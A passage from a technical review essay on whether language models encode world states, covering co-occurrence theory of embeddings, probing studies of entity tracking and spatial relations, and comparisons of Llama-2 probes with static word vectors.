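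Early language models did not clearly do better. Liétard and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* that small language models held "limited" information about city coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark later got much higher scores from Llama-2, which made the map harder to dismiss as noise. Those scores don't by themselves refute the word-association view, because Llama-2 was also trained on far more text.

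### From counts to vectors

These studies showed that word statistics contain geographic information, but did not explain why it takes a form that a linear probe can read. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives that form from counts of how often words occur together.

Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and let $P_i$ be how common word $i$ is. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The normalized co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from that:

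$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

The entry is zero for unrelated words. For two words that occur together twice as often as chance, it is 0.67, close to the logarithm of 2 (0.69). Dividing by how common the words are keeps a famous city from seeming closely related to every other word just because it is mentioned often.

Earlier work by several of the same researchers showed that training word2vec is approximately the same as looking for vectors whose dot products match $M$. If $W$ is the matrix with one word vector per row, training approximately minimizes $\|WW^\top - M\|^2$. The solution depends on the eigenvectors of $M$. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by $M$ only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. With room for $d$ entries in each word vector,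 the best fit uses the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues:

$$W_{i\mu} = \Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{\lambda_\mu},$$

where $\Phi_{i\mu}$ is the number that eigenvector $\mu$ assigns to word $i$ and $\lambda_\mu$ is its eigenvalue. If some of the strongest eigenvectors of $M$ happen to vary with latitude, then latitude will be easy to read from the word vectors.

Karkada and colleagues then add one assumption, which they call translation symmetry. Among words that lie on a common scale, such as months, years or places, co-occurrence relative to chance depends only on how far apart two words are on that scale. They checked this on English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most frequent words and 2.72 billion words of text. For both months and years, the average co-occurrence closely follows the interval between the words, and falls roughly exponentially as it grows.

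### Four places on a line

A small example shows how position comes out of such a matrix. Take four places, evenly spaced along a road, and suppose that their similarity is 1 for a place with itself, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 at a distance of two and 0.125 at a distance of three:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.25 & 0.125 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.125 & 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

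Multiplying $M$ by the list $(-2, -1, 1, 2)$ gives the same list back, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. For the first place, the sum is $-2 - 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = -2$. After centring, which removes what all four places have in common, this eigenvector has the largest eigenvalue. The true positions, measured from the middle of the road in half-steps, are $(-3, -1, 1, 3)$, and their correlation with the eigenvector is 0.99. The eigenvector was calculated from the similarities alone.

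Two more eigenvectors remain after centring. The vector $(1, -1, -1, 1)$, with eigenvalue 0.56, separates the ends of the road from the middle, and $(-1, 2, -2, 1)$, with eigenvalue 0.375, changes sign at every step. Patterns that change slowly get larger eigenvalues because multiplying by $M$ replaces each place's value with a weighted sum in which nearby places count most, so similar neighbouring values add up and opposite ones cancel.

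A linear probe can now recover the positions exactly:

$$(-3,-1,1,3) = 1.4\,(-2,-1,1,2) + 0.2\,(-1,2,-2,1).$$

Most of the work is done by the slow pattern, and the fast one makes a small correction.

The example is also relevant to Gurnee and Tegmark's held-out block tests, because it shows that vectors built only from co-occurrence can pass a held-out test, at least when the missing place is close to the others. With the places numbered 0 to 3, a probe fitted to the leading eigenvector using only places 0, 1 and 2 predicts a position of 2.71 for place 3. The eigenvector came from text that mentions place 3, just as Llama-2's training text mentioned France even when French towns were left out of the probe's training data.

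Co-occurrence need not follow distance on a map, though. Towns in the same country share a government, a language and a football league, and texts may mention them together for those reasons more than because they are close. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, analyze the case where similarity depends on distance in a tree of categories, such as organisms divided into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. Apart from patterns that depend only on a word's depth in the tree, the strongest eigenvectors separate the broad branches first and then the finer ones. They find this structure in word2vec and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google.

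Nava and Wyart did not test places. But if text linked towns mainly by continent and country, the same mathematics would produce the hierarchy of regional features that Gurnee and Tegmark's tests did not rule out. Word statistics could therefore produce either a smooth map or nested regions, and real text probably mixes the two.

### Why a linear probe can read waves

When there are many evenly spaced places, the eigenvectors become waves. This is easiest to prove on a ring, where the last place is next to the first. Shifting every place by one step leaves a matrix of this kind unchanged, and Karkada and colleagues use the standard result that the eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves. The longest waves have the largest eigenvalues when co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, as it roughly does for months and years.

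How does a probe turn waves into a coordinate? It adds them up, as a Fourier series does. If $x$ runs from −1 to 1 around the ring, then

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \frac{\sin 2\pi x}{2} + \frac{\sin 3\pi x}{3} - \cdots\right).$$

The $n$-th sine wave accounts for a share $6/(\pi^2 n^2)$ of the variance in $x$. The first gives 61%, the second 15% and the third about 7%, so three waves recover 83%. After $R$ waves, the remaining squared error is roughly $6/(\pi^2 R)$ of the variance. The ring is hard to fit because the coordinate jumps from 1 back to −1 where the ends meet, and smooth waves reproduce a jump badly. On the open road with four places, a single pattern recovered 98% of the variance.

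On a map, waves can run north–south, east–west or in any direction between, and only the ones that run exactly north–south help with latitude. The number of waves up to frequency $R$ grows as $R^D$ in $D$ dimensions, so a probe with access to the $r$ strongest components reaches a frequency of only about $r^{1/D}$. Karkada and colleagues prove that the best linear probe has a squared error that shrinks at least as fast as

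$$\varepsilon^2(r) \sim r^{-1/D}.$$

Guaranteeing that the squared error halves takes twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. A few dozen components give a useful estimate for either. This matches the rough order that Gurnee and Tegmark got from a few principal components of Llama-2. If the co-occurrence account is right, word2vec would show the same thing.

Karkada and colleagues tested the formula on Wikipedia word vectors for the years from 1900 to 2020, fitting the probe to 60 randomly chosen years at a time. The error on those years fell at about the predicted rate as they added components. The error on the other years rose sharply when the number of components reached the number of training years, a familiar symptom of overfitting. A penalty on large weights, like the one Gurnee and Tegmark used, removed the spike.

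### Circles, ripples and the word "linear"

The months of the year really do lie on a ring, since December is next to January. The slowest wave takes a year to complete, and it comes as a pair, a cosine and a sine. Shifting the cosine by three months turns it into the sine, and because shifts don't change the matrix, the two have the same eigenvalue. The leading two components of month $m$ are therefore proportional to

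$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\; \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right),$$

which puts the twelve months on a circle in the right order. The next components rise and fall twice a year and bend the circle into a saddle.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, had already found circles for months and days of the week inside language models. Karkada and colleagues found the circle of months in word vectors from Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters. A table of how often words occur together has the same shape, so the circle can be explained without supposing that the language model discovered the cycle of the seasons.

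Years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve. The four places on the road show its basic shape. On their two strongest components, they sit at about (−0.63, 0.38), (−0.32, −0.38), (0.32, −0.38) and (0.63, 0.38), which form a U. More years add more components, each oscillating faster and with a smaller amplitude than the last, and these add ripples to the U. The theory predicts the amplitude and frequency of each ripple, and the curve for the years 1700 to 2020 in Wikipedia word vectors follows the predictions fairly well. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because so much of Wikipedia is about those years that they break the rule that only the interval between two years matters.

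A linear probe for the year can succeed even if the years lie on a curve, as one did for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so its success does not show that the encoding is linear in the sense of having one direction for "later". If the years lie on a curve, adding more and more of the probe's direction to the vector for 1900 produces a point off the curve, which may not correspond to any year, instead of the vector for 1950. Adding a direction did work in the Othello edits, but each square has only three possible states, so there is no long curve to leave.

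A poor linear score can be just as misleading, because the score depends on the choice of labels, as with "mine" and "theirs" in Othello. Suppose a model places the twelve months evenly around a perfect circle. A linear probe for the month's number, from 1 to 12, could explain at most 63% of the variance, because the number jumps from 12 back to 1 between neighboring points. A linear probe for the cosine and sine of the month's angle would recover both perfectly.

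### Deleting the months from each other's company

Removing the information about how often month names appear near each other, such as "June" near "July", does not destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to exactly what chance would give, which made every month-to-month entry of $M$ zero, and then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for the 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors were close to the original co-occurrence values. The researchers left "May" out when choosing the axes because it is also a common verb.

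The paper's abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. That would be a slightly harsher test, because such sentences often contain other seasonal words, and resetting the matrix entries keeps the counts between those words and the months. I doubt removing the sentences would change the result much, because most seasonal words also appear in plenty of sentences that name only one month or none.

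These other words restore the circle. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and the reverse is true of "beach". Two winter months get similar vectors because they occur with similar words, even if they never appear together. Karkada and colleagues confirmed this by building vectors from just the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with no month-to-month information, and the circle came back. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order.

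They explain the robustness with a latent variable, a quantity that never appears in the counts but influences many of them. Here it is the time of year, $t$. Each word $i$ has a favourite time $t_i$, and its probability rises and falls around that time:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr),$$

where $g$ is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If two words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

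$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\,\bigl(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\bigr),$$

where $K$ depends only on the gap between the two favourite times. The symmetry that Karkada and colleagues first assumed now follows from the model. The waves also become very hard to disturb. Their eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas wiping out the months changes only 144 entries, however large the vocabulary. With thousands of seasonal words, the strongest eigenvectors barely move. The vectors do have to be much shorter than the vocabulary, since with unlimited room they could fit the deleted entries as well.

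I think this is the strongest part of the word-association view, but it also makes the view less deflationary. The circle reflects a hidden variable that affects the use of thousands of words, rather than which months people mention together. Compressing the word counts recovers that variable, which is close to Gurnee and Tegmark's argument about compression. The two sides still disagree about whether a language model does anything here that a compressed table of word counts would not.

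### How far the theory reaches

The proofs cover only word embeddings. The evidence for language models is that the same shapes appear in them, and it comes mainly from Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma, a text embedding model with 308 million parameters. Karkada and colleagues also cite several studies reporting that language models learn simple statistics, such as those of word pairs, before more complex ones. This makes it plausible that pair statistics shape the geometry that later learning builds on, but does not prove it.

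The evidence for geography is also looser than for months and years. Because states do not lie on a regular grid, Karkada and colleagues had to compute the eigenvectors numerically instead of using a formula. They did this for the 48 contiguous US states, assuming that co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, and chose the two parameters by eye. They then compared the resulting patterns with those in word vectors, EmbeddingGemma and Gemma 2 2B. The patterns that vary gradually across the country look alike in all of them. For Gemma 2 2B, they left out the strongest pattern because it separated states by whether their names take two tokens, as in "West Virginia" and "New York". Location was therefore not the largest source of variation among the states in the language model.

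Even for word vectors, the theory's simplest version wrongly assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues. On Wikipedia, about half are negative. A weaker assumption repairs the proofs, but while the fitted curves match the waves' relative sizes and frequencies, they still usually miss their absolute size. The theory also doesn't predict how accurate a probe on Llama-2 should be, or how much of that accuracy word vectors alone would reach. Barenholtz has measured the word vectors' share directly.

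The main thing the proofs leave out is context. A static vector for "May" has to cover both the month and the verb, which pulls it off the circle. When Gemma 2 2B receives "May" alone, the word's representation stays out of place through all the layers. When "May" follows "The month of the year is", its representation moves toward its proper position through the layers. Counts of which words occur together can explain why the circle exists, but the model has to use the sentence to place "May" on it. Other quantities have no word of their own. For example, a model must compute the number of characters already on a line, which Gurnee and colleagues studied, from each new text, and no table of which words occur together contains it.

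## The view that models keep partial states suited to the task

A model has to work out much of what happens in a story afresh from each text, as it does the number of characters on a line. Suppose a text says that a chest contains only a key, and then that you pick up the key. The chest is now empty, although no sentence says so. Counting which words occur near "chest" in other texts wouldn't help, because the chests in those texts contain different things.

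The contents of a chest are new in every text and can change from one sentence to the next, like the discs on an Othello board. They are therefore a fairer test of whether web-trained models track a changing state as Othello-GPT does than the latitude of Lyon, which is fixed and which a model can learn once and store. On the third view, these models track such states only in part, computing what the next words or the current task require.

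### Beakers and text adventures

Evidence that language models track changing situations is older than Othello-GPT. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied BART and T5, two models pretrained on broad collections of text, using two datasets of short texts. Each text in the Alchemy dataset lists the amount and colour of liquid in several beakers, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Each text in the TextWorld dataset is a simple, program-generated text adventure with a room, a player's actions and the game's responses. The researchers trained each model further on one of these datasets (fine-tuning), then froze it and fitted probes.

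A text adventure leaves some facts unspecified, such as which door an old key fits. The probe therefore labels each statement about the world as true if it holds in every situation that fits the text so far, false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in only some. To classify a statement about a beaker, the probe takes the model's encoding of that statement and the average activation over the words that first described the beaker.

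Those words come before all the instructions, so in a model such as Llama-2, their activations could not reflect anything that happens later. But BART and T5 process their input with an encoder whose attention runs in both directions, so later sentences can update the activations of earlier words.

The table shows the percentage of entities, and of whole situations, for which the probe got every statement right.

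| Source of the prediction | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, whole | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART, pretrained only | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Best model fine-tuned without pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
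| Best model with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

Most of the improvement over a random network comes from pretraining on general text. For Alchemy, though, the improvement is modest. Ignoring every instruction would still give the correct state for 62.7% of the beakers, and the best probe reaches 75.5%. Getting a whole situation right is a harsh standard, since even a probe that is right on 99.6% of Othello squares would get all 64 right only about 77% of the time if its errors were independent. Even so, the best Alchemy result by that standard is only 14.3%.

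Li, Nye and Andreas also edited the activations and reported predictable effects on the text the models then generated. So the models seem to use at least some of the state the probes find. But each probe uses only the activations for the words that refer to the entity in question, so the results don't show that any single activation contains the whole situation, as one does in Othello-GPT.

### What a task requires

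Later work did not always find such states. Kim and Schuster (2023) reported negative results on a similar but harder test. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, argue that the results conflict because many tasks don't require the full state. Suppose a text describes which objects are in which boxes. A model that only has to output the number of objects in each box can track those counts without representing which object is where. A probe for the location of a particular object would then fail, even though the model represents everything it needs for the task.

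They make this precise with a theory from reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions $a$ in states $s$ and receives rewards. An abstraction is a function $\phi$ that merges some states and treats them as the same. How much it may merge depends on what it has to preserve:

- At the general level, two merged states must give the same reward for every action and lead to the same merged states with the same probabilities. This is enough to predict what will happen next.
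- At the value level, they must satisfy $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action, where $Q^*$ is the total future reward from taking an action and acting optimally afterwards. This is enough to compare all the available actions, but not to predict the world.
- At the policy level, they only need to have the same best action, $\pi^*(s_1) = \pi^*(s_2)$.

Their task, RePlace, separates these levels. In one example, five containers stand in a row. The first contains a car and a key, the second a creature and a letter, the third a beer, the fourth a coat, and the fifth a crown. The agent is at the second container. It has to move the beer to the container with the coat and end up holding the key and the letter.

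The full description includes everything, even the names of the containers. The general level drops the names, since no action depends on them, but keeps the location of every object. The value level keeps the agent's position, what it holds, what is within reach and the stops it still has to make. The policy level keeps only the next step, picking up the letter from the container at the agent's current location, so it doesn't include where the crown is.

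Li, Cao and Cheung probed the activation that each model uses to choose its next action. Their probes had a hidden layer, but linear probes did almost as well for Llama-2-13B on everything except the objects within reach and the remaining stops. The table shows how far the probes' F1 scores exceed those of random guessing, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Prompted" models saw two worked examples, and the small transformer learned only this task.

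| What the probe predicts | Level | Llama-2-13B, prompted | Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | Phi-3-medium, prompted | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of containers | Full only | 21 | 18 | 40 | 17 |
| Contents of each container | General | 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| What the agent holds | Value | 32 | 29 | 29 | 27 |
| Agent's position | Value | 17 | 98 | 76 | 93 |
| Objects within reach | Value | 44 | 91 | 43 | 74 |
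| Remaining stops | Value | 0 | 59 | 8 | 14 |
| Next object to handle | Policy | 12 | 80 | 37 | 3 |
| Where that object is | Policy | 18 | 92 | 60 | 54 |

With prompting alone, Llama-2-13B completed only 3% of the tasks, and the probes recovered little at any level. After fine-tuning, it completed 88%, and the probes recovered the next step well but almost nothing about the contents of the containers. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern. Phi-3-medium, which completed 19% of the tasks without fine-tuning, showed a weaker form of it.

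Some results fit this view less well. The agent has to know what it is holding, yet the score for this stays near 30 in every model, and fine-tuning does not raise it. Phi-3-medium also retains the names of containers better than the other models, although these names are useless for the task.

Object colours are irrelevant in the original task, but a further experiment used a version in which the agent also has to paint objects, and may only use a colour that the object does not already have. Probes for the colours a nearby object did not have scored 38 on a Llama-2-13B model fine-tuned on the painting version and 0 on one fine-tuned on the original. Probes for the colours of objects in general scored no higher than 2 on either model. The encoding changed when the task was changed, which is good evidence that the task determines what the activation encodes.

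However, when Li, Cao and Cheung probed the activations at the words for the objects instead of at the last token, the score for the containers' contents in fine-tuned Llama-2-13B rose to 96. This is less impressive than it sounds, since the prompt states where each object starts and most objects don't move. But it shows that the activation at the last token omits facts that the model can still look up elsewhere in the text.

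They also question what the Othello result shows, arguing that one can reconstruct most of the board from the set of legal moves. A model that kept only what it needed to predict moves would therefore look just like one with a full world model. This seems too strong for a single position, because a handful of legal moves late in the game cannot determine the colours of fifty discs. The broader point holds, though, because a model can ignore very little of the board and still predict legal moves.

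### A running state or an answer assembled on demand

If the facts are spread over the text, a model could still update them as it reads, or it could gather the relevant ones only when it reaches a question. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests which it does. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes and then lists up to twelve operations, such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". It ends with a query such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete with the box's contents.

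On the first hypothesis, the model keeps a running state of the whole world. Some activation should then contain the contents of all seven boxes, whichever one the query is about. On the second, the model assembles the state of one box once the query names it, and the last activation contains only that. The researchers fitted three sets of linear probes to the activation at the final "the", with one probe in each set for each of the 100 possible objects:

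- Global probes predict which of the seven boxes an object is in, or that it is in none. Chance is about 12%.
- Local probes predict whether the object is in the queried box. Chance is about 50%.
- Mention probes predict only whether the text has mentioned the object.

Most of the 100 objects never appear in a given text, so a probe can score well by calling every object absent. The researchers therefore also report accuracy on the objects that appear, which they call non-trivial accuracy. In CodeLlama-13B, a model that Meta trained further on code, the global probes never reach 30% on this measure, while the local probes get close to 90%. The mention probes also do well, so the activation contains information about the other objects, but not about which box each one is in. The global probes also fail on Llama-3.1-70B.

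The 90% accuracy overstates how well the model tracks the queried box. If the objects are spread evenly over seven boxes, a probe that always answered "not in this box" would be right about 86% of the time. Precision and recall are more informative. Of the objects that the local probes placed in the queried box, 57% were there (precision), and of the objects that were there, the probes found 63% (recall). The local probes did far better than guessing but were far less accurate than the Othello probes.

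By the same measures, precision is only 9% at the box number in the query, just two words before the final "the". Tang and colleagues also looked for the updated contents of a box at the end of each operation on it, and found a precision of 13% in CodeLlama-13B and 15% in Llama-3.1-70B. A probe that could detect which objects the text had mentioned, but not where they were, would score about the same. The models apparently do not work out the new contents of a box when they process the text describing the change.

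Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant operations from the text in parallel. If it instead applied them one after another in successive layers once it reached the query, probes for the earlier contents of the queried box should work best in earlier layers, and probes for the final contents in later ones. They found no such order.

Partial states would make sense given how the models learn. Othello-GPT has to predict a legal move at every step, which requires an up-to-date board. In ordinary text, the words that follow "Put the watch into Box 1" rarely depend on what is in Box 5. The model can attend to the earlier sentences if the contents of Box 5 become relevant, so working them out only then does little harm to its predictions.

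### Removing an object from everywhere

Collecting everything at once can cause errors when the order or location of an operation matters. Tang and colleagues found that the models handle "put" by binding the new object to its box, much as they bind objects in the opening description. For "remove", the models attach something like a tag to the object that makes them less likely to name it later. The tag lowers the object's rank even when the query is about a different box.

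The researchers tested whether the model uses this tag by erasing the probe's directions from the activation. In early layers of CodeLlama-13B, erasing them at the word for the object put the removed object back in the model's answer. Erasing them at the box number had no effect, even though probes could read the tag more accurately there. The activations contain the information that the object has left a particular box, but the model's answer depends on a cruder version in which the object is gone altogether.

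In the original dataset, this shortcut gives the right answer because no object appears twice and every removal is valid. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations where it should fail and wrote 300 test cases for each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
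| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is a slightly unfair test, since a person might also be unsure what the instruction meant. The second is a cleaner test, and both models often fail it. Erasing the tag restored the missing pill in about three quarters of these failures, which supports the explanation. The larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, almost never fails in the third situation, so it has some way of taking the order of operations into account.

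The main weakness of this study is that CodeLlama-13B is bad at the task. Even when the queried box is not empty, it gives the complete contents correctly at most 28.5% of the time, depending on the number of operations, so its failure to represent all seven boxes is unsurprising. Llama-3.1-70B gets 57% to 91% correct when its prompt includes two worked examples, but the probes were fitted to prompts without examples, where it got 26% to 56%. Examples may affect more than the final answer, since *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) argues that they lead models to use representations formed from the context. It also cites Lepori and colleagues, who argue that models may otherwise be unable to use these representations for later predictions.

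### Two characters on one token

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how much of a situation fits into one activation, using descriptions that do not change. They gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each with four sentences hinting at one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They then used the activation at the end of each sentence to try to read the traits of all the characters described so far.

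The model might encode "this character is brave" differently from "the previous character was brave". Their probe therefore contains four linear classifiers, which they call slots, and learns which to use for each character. If $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ and $W_k$ holds the weights of slot $k$, the predicted probabilities for the traits of character $e$ are

$$p_{e,t} = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^\top h_t\Big),$$

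where the weights $\alpha_{e,t,k}$ add up to one and also depend on the activation.

One slot specialized in the current character and another in the previous one. The probe was nearly perfect for the current character and did well for the previous one, but its accuracy dropped for characters further back, except for the first in the list. The two slots use almost unrelated directions (the correlation between their weights is 0.11). So one activation can carry two descriptions without mixing them up, but it does not hold all eight equally well.

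Bogdan and Lindsey then replaced activations with ones from altered texts to see how the model uses each slot. If Alice comes before Bob in the list, Bob's words also carry information about Alice. The model uses this information to answer who came after Alice. But when the question is whether anyone is tall, or what the tall character's name is, changing the information about Alice on Bob's words has almost no effect. The model uses the information on Alice's own words instead, even though a probe could answer these questions from Bob's words.

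Some sentences seem to require a model to store two facts on one word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at identifying who prepares what. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, also regularly made mistakes, though most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models in the test, mostly answered correctly. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that such models may have developed better ways of binding facts together, but they could not examine the models' internals. The limits that researchers find in open models may therefore not apply to the best closed ones.

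### Sentences that name the answer

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They generated sentences such as "The cup is above the table" from 61 household objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct identified the relation with an accuracy of 1.00 at all three layers they tested. Two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and a Qwen3 model, arranged the relations similarly.

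But the sentence already contains the word "above", which is the relation the probe has to identify. The test sentences use new objects but the same six relations, so a probe that only detects which relation word the model has just read would also score perfectly. A better test would use a relation that the text leaves unstated, such as whether the activation shows that the lamp is above the table after the model reads that the cup is above the table and the lamp is above the cup.

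Tehenan and colleagues have evidence that goes beyond single words. They find that the directions for "above" and "below" are opposites, and that adding "above" to "right" gives roughly the direction for "diagonally above and right". Most of this regularity appears only after they project the directions onto a few dimensions. In the full activation space, the combined directions are about 67° away from the ones they should match, compared with about 6° in the projection. Since they chose the projection to capture the differences between the relations, it would tend to make the geometry look more regular than it is. Opposites and combinations could also come from how people use these words, as the word-association view would predict.

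They also added the direction for a relation to the model's last activation and asked where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of 600 cases. It matched every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79% of the time for "right", 62% for "in front" and only 5% for "behind". This shows that the direction affects the output, but the output is again just the relation word. In contrast, Othello-GPT changed which moves it predicted after researchers flipped a disc in its internal representation of the board, even though the edit did not specify those moves.

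The scenes are also static, and Tehenan and colleagues say they did not study movement. Models do less well when a task requires combining several spatial facts. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* tests models on grid mazes and finds that they treat each question independently instead of building up knowledge of the maze. The evidence comes from the models' written answers and reasoning, and it fits the idea that they assemble what they need for each question.

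### How these encodings compare with Othello-GPT

These results clearly show only one of the four properties of a clean encoding, linear readout. Linear probes recover most of the state information that the models encode, including entity states in BART and T5, the contents of a queried box, and the traits of the current character.

None of the studies of changing situations comes close to recovering the whole state. The best result is for T5 on TextWorld, where a probe got 58.6% of situations entirely right, but only when it read each entity's state from the words for that entity. There is also no good evidence that models encode every change. BART and T5 reflect some of the changes in a text, but CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B do not seem to update their encoding of a box when the text describes an operation on it.

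Editing the representations changes behaviour in several of these models, so they partly have the fourth property. Each edit affects only one removed object, character's trait or relation word. No one has yet edited a web-trained model's full state for a described situation and found that its predictions follow the new state, as Othello-GPT's do even for impossible boards.

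## What language models add to word vectors and to the input text

The first two views conflict most directly over fixed facts, such as the latitude of Lyon. If probes on Llama-2 succeed only because texts describe neighbouring places with similar words, probes on simple word vectors should do about as well on the same places. If the language model has learned something like a map, probes on its activations should do clearly better, especially at placing towns relative to each other.

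Two preprints make this comparison on the datasets that Gurnee and Tegmark released. Barenholtz fits probes to static word embeddings, and Garg fits them to only the spelling of the names. Each paper has a single author, and the current versions of both date from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check them.

### Averaging the words in a name

Barenholtz used three standard sets of word vectors: GloVe, word2vec and fastText. He represented each place or person by the average of the vectors for the words in the name, skipping words missing from a set. This covered 85–92% of the places and 97–98% of the historical figures. The table shows R² on about 7,000 test items of each kind, next to the scores Gurnee and Tegmark reported for Llama-2.

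| Source of the prediction | World places | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| word2vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2, from 7B to 70B | 0.88–0.91 | 0.79–0.84 |

Word vectors predict roughly half the variance without any context. They scored higher in the first version of the paper, from March 2026, but on much smaller samples.

Barenholtz also looked for the words whose vectors are most similar to those of places in a given direction. Places further east are closer to British spellings, such as "learnt" and "organising", and places further west are closer to the names of American universities, such as "purdue" and "baylor". Southern places are closer to "dengue" and "madagascar". None of these words is a coordinate, but a place's similarity to a single word can correlate with its latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

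The language models still do much better. On the same test items, R² is 0.28 to 0.41 higher for Llama-2-7B than for GloVe, and 0.21 to 0.29 higher for Pythia-2.8B. Part of this advantage could come from combining the tokens of a name. To check, Barenholtz averaged each model's input vectors over all the tokens, before any layer had processed them. R² was only 0.52 to 0.60, about the same as for the static embeddings, so most of the advantage comes from the layers' processing.

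### How much the country alone predicts

To find out what the extra accuracy consists of, Barenholtz compared the probes with an oracle, a predictor that receives the right answer to part of the problem. For places, the oracle receives each place's true country and predicts that country's average coordinates. This is the predictor that already beat Llama-2-70B.

The oracle does so well because most of the variance in coordinates lies between countries. If $\bar y_c$ is the average latitude of the $n_c$ places in country $c$ and $\bar y$ is the overall average, the share of the variance between countries is

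$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\bar y_c - \bar y)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

Differences between countries account for 96% of the variance in towns' latitude and 97% of the variance in their longitude, so a probe can get a very high R² with almost no information about where towns lie within their countries. For year of death, differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variance, and an oracle that receives only the century has an R² of 1.00 after rounding.

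A better test of a map is whether the probe puts places in the right order within a group. Barenholtz subtracted each group's average from both the predictions and the true values, then calculated the correlation $r$ between the remainders. In the table, pairs of numbers are for latitude and longitude, in that order.

| Representation | R², places | r within continents | r within countries | R², year of death | r within centuries |
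|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| word2vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.39 / 0.18 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Country or century oracle | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.82 | – | 1.00 | – |

Llama-2-7B orders places within continents far better than word vectors do, but the oracle does even better, so most of this improvement could come from identifying the country. Within countries, the correlations are low for every representation. Replacing each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country raises R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The differences that the probe predicts between places in the same country therefore make its predictions less accurate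 overall.

Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage is mostly coarse sorting into the right country or century. For places this seems right, but the evidence about centuries is weaker than it looks. Suppose a model has a smooth but blurred timeline, in which centuries play no special role and errors are equally large everywhere. For an ordinary regression, the expected correlation within centuries is then

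$$r = \sqrt{\frac{(1-\eta^2)R^2}{(1-\eta^2)R^2 + 1 - R^2}}.$$

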